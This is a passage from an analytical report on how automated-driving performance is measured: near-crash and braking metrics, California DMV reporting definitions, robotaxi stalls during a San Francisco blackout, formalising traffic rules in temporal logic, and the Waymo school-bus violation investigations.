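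The relation between near-crashes and crashes could be very different for an ADS than for a human driver, partly because an ADS may react faster. In the example with an 18-metre gap, a person who takes a second to react has 8 metres left and must brake at 6.3 metres per second squared. An ADS that reacts in 0.2 seconds has 16 metres left and must brake at only 3.1 metres per second squared. An ADS could therefore have many events with a short time to collision and still rarely crash.

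Detection failures, which are among the most dangerous faults an ADS can have, could instead make the near-crash count too low. An ADS that does not detect a pedestrian will not brake, so if the pedestrian gets out of the way, no braking trigger will flag the event. A time to collision based on the system's own detections will miss it too, because the pedestrian is not in the data. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking random samples of video or by using cameras and sensors independent of the ADS.

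Suppose an ADS has 100 near-crashes per million miles. If it has 11 near-crashes per crash, as in the 100-Car study, it will crash about 9 times per million miles. With 50 near-crashes per crash it will crash twice, and with 3 it will crash about 33 times. Reed proposes using milder events as warning signs only if they are statistically associated with police-reported collisions. For an ADS, this means comparing near-crashes with crashes across cities or software versions, using the same definitions and search methods. The relation may change with each major software update, so evaluators would have to keep checking it.

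## Unnecessary braking, slow driving and stopping

Evaluators who want to count unnecessary braking, such as a hard stop for a plastic bag on an empty street, usually start with deceleration, because such a stop is not a crash or near-crash. Deceleration is easy to measure because the car records its speed many times a second, and two evaluators will get the same figure from the same log. But evaluators cannot tell from the log whether the braking was necessary, because that depends on what would have happened without it, or on what a good driver would have done. San Francisco's transport agency told California's DMV that hard braking can be a sign of either excellent or unduly risky driving (SFMTA, 2025).

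### Three tests of "unnecessary"

People who call braking unnecessary may be applying any of three tests:

- **Empty-road test.** The braking was unnecessary if nothing was there.
- **No-collision test.** Even if something was there, the braking was unnecessary if no collision would have followed without it.
- **Competent-driver test.** The braking was unnecessary if a competent driver with the same information would not have braked.

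The three tests give different results when a vehicle brakes for a plastic bag. Under the empty-road test, the braking is justified because the bag was real. Under the no-collision test, the answer depends on whether touching a bag counts as a collision. Under the competent-driver test, the braking is unnecessary, at least if the driver could see that it was only a bag.

Three other cases are harder:

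| Case | Empty-road test | No-collision test | Competent-driver test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS brakes for a ghost, an obstacle that does not exist | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, unless "information" includes the ghost |
| It brakes for a pedestrian who might step out but does not | Necessary | Unnecessary | Depends on the risk and on how hard it braked |
| It waits behind a double-parked van | Necessary | Depends on whether the alternative is to drive on or to go round | The stop was necessary, but a long wait was not |

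Something like a reflection or a cloud of steam can cause an ADS to detect a ghost, an obstacle that isn't there. If the competent driver in the test is given the ADS's own list of obstacles, braking for a ghost would always be excused, since anyone who believed there was a stationary car ahead would brake. If the driver is given only what a person could see, some good braking would be counted as a fault. For example, a roof-mounted sensor may detect a child behind a parked car before a human driver could, and the ADS should brake for that child. The fairest version of the test gives the imaginary driver everything the sensors could detect, correctly interpreted.

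Whether braking for the pedestrian is undesirable depends largely on how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at 30 mph that reacts in 0.2 seconds and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so an emergency stop is premature if the pedestrian is 25 metres away. Slowing gently to 20 mph is sensible because it cuts the stopping distance to about 7 metres. A competent driver would probably slow down without braking hard.

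The no-collision test classes both responses as unnecessary because it relies on hindsight. If one in 50 such pedestrians steps out, the test counts 49 of every 50 precautions as mistakes. The car cannot predict which pedestrian will step out, so an engineer who removed those 49 precautions would also remove the one that was needed.

Suppose a parked van blocks an autonomous car's lane. The oncoming lane clears after 10 seconds, but the car waits behind the van for four minutes. A deceleration trigger would record at most an ordinary stop, because the problem is the waiting rather than the braking. The competent-driver test can separate the justified 10 seconds from the other 3 minutes 50 seconds, although reviewers could disagree about whether the van's driver seemed about to return.

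The empty-road test is the easiest to apply consistently, but it misses every overreaction to a real object. The no-collision test requires simulating what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked, which relies on the same assumptions that make simulated takeovers uncertain. The competent-driver test is closest to what people usually mean by "unnecessary", but it depends on judgement, and experienced reviewers often disagreed when they graded near-crashes. A reasonable compromise is to report hard stops where nothing was confirmed to be in the way separately, and have several reviewers apply the competent-driver test to a random sample of the other hard stops.

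All three tests apply only to the moment of braking, so they miss earlier mistakes. If a robotaxi approaches a crossing too fast and then brakes hard for someone already on it, the braking counts as necessary under all three. SFMTA's letter mentions this kind of event, in which sudden braking is needed only because the car did not drive defensively.

### Federal investigations of unexpected braking

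NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking mainly through complaints and crashes. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. In the previous nine months, 354 owners had complained that the cars' driver-assistance features braked unexpectedly at highway speeds. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints.

Complaints rose from about 0.9 to 1.8 per thousand cars, but this is weak evidence that the cars were braking more often. News coverage of the investigation may have prompted more owners to complain. Owners also apply their own version of the competent-driver test, usually without knowing what the car had detected.

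NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation in December 2022 over inappropriately hard braking and cars that became immobilised. It knew of three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. This braking would pass the empty-road test because the approaching road user was real, even though a competent driver would hardly ever respond that way. NHTSA closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles to update their software.

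NHTSA began investigating Zoox in May 2024, after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. It closed the investigation in 2025, after Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to update their software.

All three investigations focused on whether the braking surprised people. This is sensible for a regulator looking for defects, since the main danger is a surprised driver behind, but it favours cars that brake with nobody behind them. It also gives other companies no number to judge their own braking against.

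### Slow driving and hesitation

Slow driving gets much less attention on public roads than in simulation, where CARLA and nuPlan both penalise it. None of the reports in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the testing rules adopted in April 2026, covers slow driving that ends without a collision, a system failure or an immobilisation. Since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice for an apparent traffic violation, which could include obstructing traffic, but only if they see it happen.

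An evaluator could measure slow driving by the delay it causes. At a normal traffic speed of 25 mph, a 400-metre block takes about 36 seconds. A robotaxi averaging 15 mph takes about 60 seconds, so five drivers stuck behind it would lose two minutes in total.

Slow driving has to be measured against a normal speed, which is difficult to choose. If people drive at 32 mph where the limit is 25 mph, a robotaxi that obeys the limit is 22% slower than the traffic, so comparing it with the traffic would penalise it for obeying the law. Using the speed limit instead would penalise it for slowing down in heavy rain.

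Hesitation is harder to measure, because the car may be stationary for a good reason. An evaluator can count the gaps in traffic that the car could have used but didn't. Suppose most drivers would turn left into a seven-second gap, and a robotaxi lets four such gaps pass before it turns. The count is four, but it could be higher if the evaluator lowered the threshold to six seconds. The evaluator would also have to check that no pedestrian was blocking the turn.

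Short hesitations can add up to more delay than a long stop. A hundred pauses of 10 seconds each take almost 17 minutes, but a count of stops longer than two minutes would include none of them.

### California's braking threshold

Section 227.66 of the testing rules adopted by the California DMV defines a reportable braking event as one in which the ADS brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds and the car loses at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). The event must also happen on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or higher.

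Five metres per second squared is about 0.51 g, lower than the 0.65 g hard-braking trigger in the SHRP 2 study. An earlier draft, visible in the California DMV's marked-up text, set the threshold at 0.5 g, with a loss of 7 mph within one second, and had no minimum speed limit. The two versions compare as follows for some invented stops:

| Constant braking | Loss of speed | Posted limit | Earlier draft | Final rule |
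|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 m/s² for 2 seconds | 22 mph | 45 mph | Counts | Does not count |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | 6.2 mph | 45 mph | Does not count | Does not count |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.6 seconds | 7.4 mph | 45 mph | Counts | Counts |
| 8 m/s² for 1.5 seconds | 27 mph | 30 mph | Counts | Does not count |

The first row falls in the small gap between the two deceleration thresholds, where few real events will occur. The last row is more important because it describes a nearly complete emergency stop that the final rule excludes only because of the speed limit. The running example of the robotaxi and the plastic bag also takes place on a street with a 30 mph limit, so that stop would not count however hard the car braked.

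The final wording is also unclear about stops that begin hard and then ease off, so two companies could in good faith count them differently. If a car brakes at 5.5 metres per second squared for half a second and then at 2 for another second, it loses 4.75 metres per second in total, but only 2.75 in the hard phase. The event counts if the threshold of 3 metres per second applies to the whole loss of speed, but not if it applies to the hard phase alone.

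#### The 35 mph floor

SFMTA objected to the speed-limit floor in its letter of 18 December 2025. It said that San Francisco had seen more automated driving than anywhere else in California but had virtually no roads with limits of 35 mph or more, apart from freeways. It therefore expected few or no braking reports from the city's streets. It also pointed out that cars travelling at less than 35 mph can kill pedestrians and cyclists, who are least likely to be on freeways. It asked the DMV at least to include any braking that involved a possible conflict with a vulnerable road user.

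The final rule keeps the floor and has no such exception. The California DMV says it set the floor because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. It also wanted to avoid "over-reporting of benign safety maneuvers", which might mislead the public about how safe the vehicles are.

The concern about benign braking is reasonable, but a speed-limit floor addresses it poorly. The floor counts a justified emergency stop on a 45 mph road but excludes a stop for a nonexistent object on a 30 mph street. San Francisco's proposed exception would not have solved this problem either, because much of the braking for pedestrians is good driving, but it would at least have captured events on the streets where people walk.

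#### What a braking report can show

Each report must give the type of object that the ADS "perceived to trigger the braking action". The choices include another vehicle, a vulnerable road user and "no recognized object". A system that brakes for a ghost car has recognised a car, so the company would report "another vehicle" rather than "no recognized object". The report would then look like one about a real vehicle.

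The DMV chose this wording partly so that companies could fill in the reports automatically. It accepted their concern that identifying the object would require laborious manual review. But without that review, the reports cannot be used for even the empty-road test.

The reports also give the distance to the object and the closing speed when it triggered the braking, which allows a rough check for overreaction. If the object was 40 metres away and the closing speed was 12 metres per second, constant braking at 1.8 metres per second squared would have been enough. At 15 metres, the car would have needed 4.8. Braking at more than 5 looks excessive at 40 metres and about right at 15.

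The calculation assumes that the object was in the car's path and kept its speed. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the closing speed may still be only 1 metre per second when the robotaxi responds. At a distance of 15 metres, the formula then gives a required deceleration of 0.03 metres per second squared, which makes a sensible emergency stop look unnecessary. An analyst could use the figures to choose events for video review, but should not label the braking unnecessary from the figures alone.

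The rules also make it hard to calculate a meaningful rate, because companies report total test miles under each permit without separating them by speed limit. Suppose a company has 20 braking events in a million test miles, but drives only 100,000 of those miles on roads where events count. Its apparent rate is 20 per million miles, while its rate on those roads is 200 per million. A company that does more of its testing on slow streets will therefore appear to brake less.

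The braking data include little commercial driving. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to submit the previous 12 months of braking events when it first applies for a deployment permit. The regular reports after that cover collisions, immobilisations, system failures and mileage, but not hard braking. If a software update made a commercial fleet brake for obstacles that weren't there, these reports would show the problem only if the braking led to one of the events they cover.

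### When a stopped car counts as immobilised

A car that stops gently and stays there needs a different definition. Section 227.02 of the California DMV's testing rules defines a vehicle immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane on a public road when a driverless vehicle cannot continue the driving task. The stop only counts if someone has to retrieve the vehicle, or if a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it.

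The definition sets no minimum time. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required the vehicle to be unable to continue for a "significant amount" of time, which is vague but makes duration relevant. Under the adopted definition, a stop counts if an employee has to drive the car away after one minute, but apparently not if the car waits 20 minutes for advice from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself.

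SFMTA warned in San Francisco's letter that a company could treat a car waiting for remote help as still able to continue, even if the wait lasted 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The final wording makes this more likely than the city suggested, because a car that resumes driving after remote advice has not needed retrieval or a human driver, however long it waited.

The reporting form partly contradicts this definition. Its list of ways to remove a stopped vehicle includes "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". A remote assistant does not drive the car, so a company that follows the definition literally would seldom have a reason to choose that option. A company that follows the form might report stops that its competitors leave out.

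The city's other main objection was to the phrase "active travel lane", which it said California law did not use. SFMTA asked whether the apron of a fire station would be an active travel lane when no fire engine was entering or leaving. It was willing to exclude motorway shoulders, but wanted the rule to say so explicitly. California's definition of a public road also includes public car parks, where it is not obvious which parts are travel lanes.

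This is how the final text compares with the city's main requests on reporting:

| San Francisco's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Count braking near vulnerable road users on slower roads | Keeps the 35 mph floor without an exception |
| Delete "active" from "active travel lane" | Keeps the word |
| Include vehicles that need towing | Includes vehicles that someone must retrieve |
| Cover long waits for remote help | Adds no time limit or explicit mention of waiting |
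| Delete "active" from the questions about emergencies | Keeps the word |
| Report mileage by county and large city | Requires no breakdown by place |

Towing is the only point on which the final text clearly does what the city wanted. The DMV's published reasons for the definition are to clarify which vehicles it covers and what kind of human intervention it requires. The DMV said several of the additional questions on the form, including those about emergencies, reflected requests for "clear safety relevance and objective criteria". The number of minutes before a human drove the car meets that standard better than whether the car was "interfering" with an emergency.

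Companies testing driverless cars must report immobilisations monthly, and those with deployed fleets must do so quarterly. San Francisco's county transportation authority had asked for immobilisation rates as well as counts, along with rates of collisions, injuries and deaths (SFCTA, 2025). The quarterly reports come with mileage, so outsiders with access to both could calculate a statewide immobilisation rate. That rate would still combine downtown streets with motorways, and it would count a stop that blocks a bus lane the same as one that delays nobody.

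Manufacturers may leave the time, place and vehicle identification number out of reports on privately owned automated cars. This protects the owners' privacy, but it prevents a city from matching a report to a blocked street.

### One blackout, several counts

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much the definition of a stop matters. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the evening to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The filing combines the city's records with three figures that Waymo had disclosed.

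Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of almost twice per car. In 96% of these stalls, the car eventually continued without manual retrieval. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

| What counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo stops longer than two minutes | 1,593 |
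| Waymo stops that needed manual retrieval | About 64 |
| Incidents reported to the city | 42 |
| Incidents in which first responders recorded moving a car | At least 4 |
| Fire department dispatch records of harm to operations | 3 |

The 64 stops are the remaining 4% of Waymo's total. Waymo rounded the percentage, so the true number could be anywhere from about 56 to 72. The figure of 64 is also a reasonable estimate of how many stops would meet California's new definition of an immobilisation, if they were all in active travel lanes. Using that definition instead of the two-minute threshold would therefore reduce the count by a factor of about 25.

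The city's figure and Waymo's do not contradict each other. Waymo's came from its fleet, so it could include stops that no one reported. The city learned of an incident only if someone contacted its services, and it excluded complaints that gave no specific location. It counted several calls about the same incident as one. A quarter of its incidents involved more than one vehicle, so the number of incidents is not the number of stopped cars.

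The city probably recorded far fewer disruptions than occurred. SFMTA says its staff were dealing with the emergency and often did not write down problems with robotaxis. For example, seven incidents of blocked transit vehicles are on record, but transit controllers described more verbally. One blocked vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

Waymo's 1,593 stops are not all evidence of bad driving, because many traffic lights were out and human drivers may also have waited more than two minutes at some junctions. A fair comparison would need the waiting times of nearby human drivers. SFMTA says it is difficult to separate the effects of the power cut from those of the stranded robotaxis.

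The two-minute threshold also excludes a car that blocks a junction for 1 minute 50 seconds. A car that waits three minutes, creeps forward and waits another three might count twice, while one that waits six minutes without moving counts once. Total blocked time would measure disruption better, particularly if it gave more weight to stops on bus routes and near fire stations.

The city could not calculate that from the totals, and it did not have the duration or location of each stop because Waymo had claimed confidentiality for the more detailed data it gave the CPUC. Waymo said evaluating the stops would require expert manual review. The city proposed a joint review and asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims about stoppages. Anyone on a public street can see where a vehicle stops and for how long, so the case for secrecy looks weak, although a complete record might reveal something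 about how a company runs its fleet.

The result also depends on when the count ends. Waymo said that it suspended service at 5.55 p.m., but most reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m. A count limited to the hours of normal service would have missed the busiest period.

### Obstruction of emergency crews

Robotaxis blocked emergency crews in San Francisco before the blackout. In an earlier filing, SFMTA described Cruise vehicles stopping unexpectedly in travel lanes and entering fire scenes. These events are a small share of all stopped cars, but a delay of a few minutes can matter far more for an ambulance than for a commuter.

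The fire department's three records from the blackout describe different kinds of obstruction. At the electrical substation where the power cut began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car so more units could get in. Elsewhere, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a building fire, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but another Waymo car blocked one of the units that followed.

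California's immobilisation form has a question about whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, but companies fill in the form only if the stop qualifies as an immobilisation. The obstruction would appear in the data if an employee had to drive away the car that blocked the ambulance, but it might not if a remote assistant got the car moving again, even if the ambulance was delayed by the same 40 minutes.

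A stopped car can also endanger an emergency crew because it might start moving. SFMTA's December letter describes an overturned vehicle near a freeway on-ramp, where firefighters found as many as five or six automated vehicles stopped nearby. The crew could not quickly tell whether these vehicles would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the injured people. The automated vehicles would not count as immobilised if they later drove away by themselves.

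The form covers groups of immobilised vehicles only if they belong to the same manufacturer and block a lane within 50 metres of one another. Two stranded vehicles from different manufacturers that blocked the same fire engine would not count as a group.

The city and the companies may also disagree about who is obstructing whom. SFMTA describes an incident in which automated vehicles came too close to an emergency scene. The response was that the vehicles could not move because emergency workers or their equipment were too close to them. A company could record this as a car trapped by an emergency, while the fire department would record it as a car that should not have been there. Under the final rules, the company decides whether its vehicle was interfering. San Francisco had asked the DMV to consider using information from emergency agencies to check whether the companies' reports were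 complete.

The time crews spend getting a car moved is another measure of obstruction. During the blackout, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 2 hours 36 minutes, an average of about five minutes. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city has also waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to reach a stopped vehicle.

California's new rules address part of this. According to the California DMV, companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close an area to automated vehicles, companies have two minutes to send their fleets an instruction to leave, but a car that is already stuck may be unable to obey it. The DMV dropped a proposed requirement for permit applicants to state their response times for retrieving vehicles, because those times vary with conditions.

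San Francisco had asked for monthly figures on how many emergency calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, but the adopted reporting sections do not require them. Although the DMV can investigate individual failures, its regular data will not show how often a company misses the 30-second standard.

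## Traffic violations and other conduct that regulators investigate

Counting broken traffic rules takes less judgement than deciding whether a stop was unnecessary, because legislators have already written the definitions. But a car can break a rule while driving well or drive badly without breaking one.

Suppose a lorry has broken down in a car's lane, and a solid line forbids crossing into the oncoming lane. A sensible driver waits until the oncoming lane is clear, crosses the line at 10 mph and returns to the original lane after passing the lorry. This is a violation if the law makes no exception for obstructions. A robotaxi that obeys the line stays within the law, but it holds up the traffic behind it until somebody tows the lorry.

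The opposite error, treating lawful driving as safe, is more dangerous. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. On a street like that, a car can stay below the posted limit and still be going too fast for the hazards a competent driver would expect. NHTSA opened an investigation, which it can do even if a car has broken no traffic law.

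### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

To count violations automatically, engineers translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. A program can then check the formula against a recording of the drive. The simplest rule about a solid line is:

G(¬cross)

G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the car must never cross the line. Britain's Highway Code is more lenient, and lets a driver cross a solid line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", that becomes:

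G(cross → (blocked ∧ clear))

The formula is exact, but someone still has to define "blocked" and "clear". If passing the lorry takes six seconds, an oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in that time. A two-second safety margin requires 107 metres of empty road, and a four-second margin requires 134. A robotaxi that pulls out with an oncoming car 120 metres away meets the two-second requirement but not the four-second one, and the Highway Code does not specify which applies.

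The Texas law on school buses is easier to translate because it lists its conditions. As Public.Law's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* sets out, the law applies to drivers approaching from either direction when a bus has stopped for students. They must stop before reaching the bus if its visual signal is operating. They may not proceed until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to go, or the signal stops. Drivers on a separate roadway are exempt, but FindLaw's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* adds that a left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate. The main part of the rule is:

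G((near ∧ signal) → (¬pass W release))

Here "near" means that the car is approaching the stopped bus on the same roadway, and "release" means that any of the three conditions for proceeding holds. W is the "weak until" operator, which means that the car must not pass until "release" becomes true, and must never pass if it stays false. The ordinary "until" operator also requires "release" to become true eventually, so it would fail a car that was still waiting correctly when the recording ended.

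An invented drive shows how the check works:

| Time | Bus signal | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Comes on | 40 metres away at 30 mph |
| 5 seconds | On | Stops 8 metres short of the bus |
| 20 seconds | On | Starts moving |
| 24 seconds | On | Passes the bus |
| 35 seconds | Goes off | Has gone |

The condition on the left of the arrow becomes true at 0 seconds. The first release comes at 35 seconds, but the car passes at 24 seconds, so the car breaks the rule. If the signal had turned off at 22 seconds, the car would have satisfied the formula. It would still have broken the law on a literal reading, because the law forbids proceeding and the car started moving at 20 seconds.

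The formula also unfairly penalises a car that cannot stop in time. Suppose a school bus's signal comes on when the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 30 mph, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds. It needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but 25 metres if it brakes more gently, at 4. An engineer could excuse cars that cannot stop safely, but would then have to decide how hard a car should brake for a school bus.

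Signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic, measures how close a car came to breaking a rule or, if it broke the rule, by how much. If the limit is 35 mph and the car's top speed is 38 mph, its margin is −3 mph. In the standard version, the margin is the value at the worst moment, so one second at 38 mph scores the same as ten minutes at that speed.

Words such as "safe" and "reasonable" are even harder to express as formulas. Legislators use them because they cannot list every situation in advance, and courts decide afterwards what they required. Driving past a school at twenty miles per hour may be reasonable at midnight but reckless at drop-off time. An engineer can add conditions for the hour, the rain and the number of children in view, but a competent driver will always notice something that is not on the list. It makes more sense to use formulas for the parts of traffic law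 that have clear conditions and have people review the rest.

Rules can also conflict, so the software needs to rank them, as in the rulebooks proposed by Censi and colleagues. A wrong ranking contributed to the best-documented series of traffic violations by an ADS.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

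On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove across the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation the agency opened on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency had counted only one incident by then, but thought there had very likely been earlier ones because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

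The Austin Independent School District in Texas had been finding many more. All 519 of its buses have had cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor, BusPatrol, filters the video and sends likely offences to the district's police. If the police agree that a car broke the law, they mail a citation to its registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

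On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 buses since the school year began, once while a student was still in the road. The letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), demanded that Waymo stop driving while students travel to and from school, from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. Waymo refused. It announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The remedy was an update, already installed between 5 and 17 November, that stopped the ADS from prioritising "do not impede" over "remain stationary".

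The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five violations don't necessarily show that the update failed. Waymo only began installing it that day, and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest violation to 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

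Later incidents are much harder to excuse. District police told FOX Business that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been on for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). In early December the district provided seven buses so that Waymo could test two cars for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

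### How each side counted

The district, the company and the federal investigators all used different event definitions:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Passes that cameras recorded and school police judged illegal | 19 by 20 November 2025, and 24 by mid-January 2026 |
| Waymo, in its recall report | Citations that it linked to the software fault | 12, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025 |
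| NHTSA, October 2025 | Media reports | 1 |
| NHTSA, November 2026 | Incidents identified during its investigation | Total confidential |

Waymo's count of 12 is lower than the district's 19 partly because Waymo includes only incidents that led to a citation and had a particular cause. Waymo's first known example, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on, was not counted because it did not lead to a citation.

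NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers a much wider set of events. It includes passing a bus that is preparing to load students, is loading or unloading them, or is just finishing, as well as passing at any time while the stop arm is out. A car that passes as the bus is getting ready, just before its signal comes on, therefore counts for NHTSA but does not break the Texas law. An allegation is enough for a pass to be included. The agency also told Waymo to count several reports of one incident separately, so adding up the reports would overstate the number of passes.

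These passes would appear in SGO crash data only if someone was hurt or something was damaged. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

In the Atlanta case, NHTSA says the school bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. Both accounts can be true. Anyone counting violations needs to establish only that the signals were on, but judging the driving also requires deciding whether the car should have recognised that. A competent driver would probably have been cautious around a stationary school bus anyway.

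The case in which responsibility is hardest to assign happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it from video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

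Under the SAE's definitions, the ADS was driving throughout, because the assistant only supplied information. NHTSA's information request covers systems "on or off the vehicle", so its investigation also includes the assistant. But an engineer checking whether the November update worked could reasonably exclude this event, because the car had stopped correctly and moved only after getting a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them driven by people.

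### Whether the fix worked

By November 2026, the main question was whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update.

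In Austin, by contrast, violations seem to have become less frequent after the update. The district had recorded 19 before the update was complete, if NewsNation's date for the latest one is right. The School Transportation News column *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* put the total at 25 about seven months into the school year, which leaves six afterwards. The rate therefore fell from about 1.5 a week to about one every three weeks, without allowing for holidays or changes in the fleet. NHTSA's majority must include many events not on Austin's list, perhaps because they happened in other cities or because its definition is wider.

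Even if most of the incidents happened after the update, the problem may not have got worse. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before an update and 30 in the 40 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Outsiders cannot calculate these rates without the agency's total or the dates. They can still conclude that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, which is what a recall is supposed to do.

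Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. It also favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). The claim about citations fits the public record, since the last incident described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* was on 25 March. But the period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only the illegal passes that somebody recorded and penalised.

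Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from November 2026, still lists 19 violations in Austin, which was the district's total a year earlier, and six in Atlanta. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final findings 12 to 24 months after its investigation opened in January 2026, so they may be some way off.

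A fair comparison with human driving must account for how often each vehicle meets a school bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and Waymo's share of these is tiny. The School Transportation News column compares rates per vehicle and calls Waymo 65 times worse, because one in four of its roughly 100 cars passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. But a robotaxi may drive many times as far each day as a private car, and so meet many more buses. If it met ten times as many, the ratio would fall to 6.5.

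The best measure of exposure is how many times a car meets a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number. According to CBS News, Waymo's safety chief said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. That figure covers the whole fleet, so dividing Austin's violations by it would give a rate that is far too low.

### Avride and Tesla

Regulators sometimes investigate conduct that no traffic law defines. According to the Machine Record, an online register of incidents, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their paths, failed to slow for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. All 16 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one caused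 a minor injury.

Reuters reported NHTSA's view that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" and "insufficient competence". A car is too assertive if it detects that a gap is too small and takes it anyway, and not competent enough if it misjudges the size of the gap. Both faults look the same to the other driver, so telling them apart requires the car's internal data. Neither term comes with a threshold, and an ADS that never pushed into traffic would get stuck at busy junctions.

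Avride said that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software might make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. This describes the assertiveness problem more precisely, but it does not obviously cover hitting stationary objects, which looks more like a lack of competence.

The rule in the Tesla case is much easier to state. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October and estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and investigate further.

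There is little evidence so far. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency lists four reports, three from social media and one complaint made directly to the agency. If that complaint is the petition itself, the four reports are just the three videos and the petition that presents them. No crashes have been reported. An evaluator with the cars' speed records could settle most of the factual dispute, but would also need to know when each school zone was active. For example, if the limit drops from 30 to 20 mph at 7.30, a car doing 28 mph is within the limit until then and 8 mph over it afterwards.

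### Notices, tests and the careful driver

A police officer who stops a speeding robotaxi has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they observe an alleged violation. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The California DMV can also demand information about "risky vehicle behavior", even if it breaks no rule.

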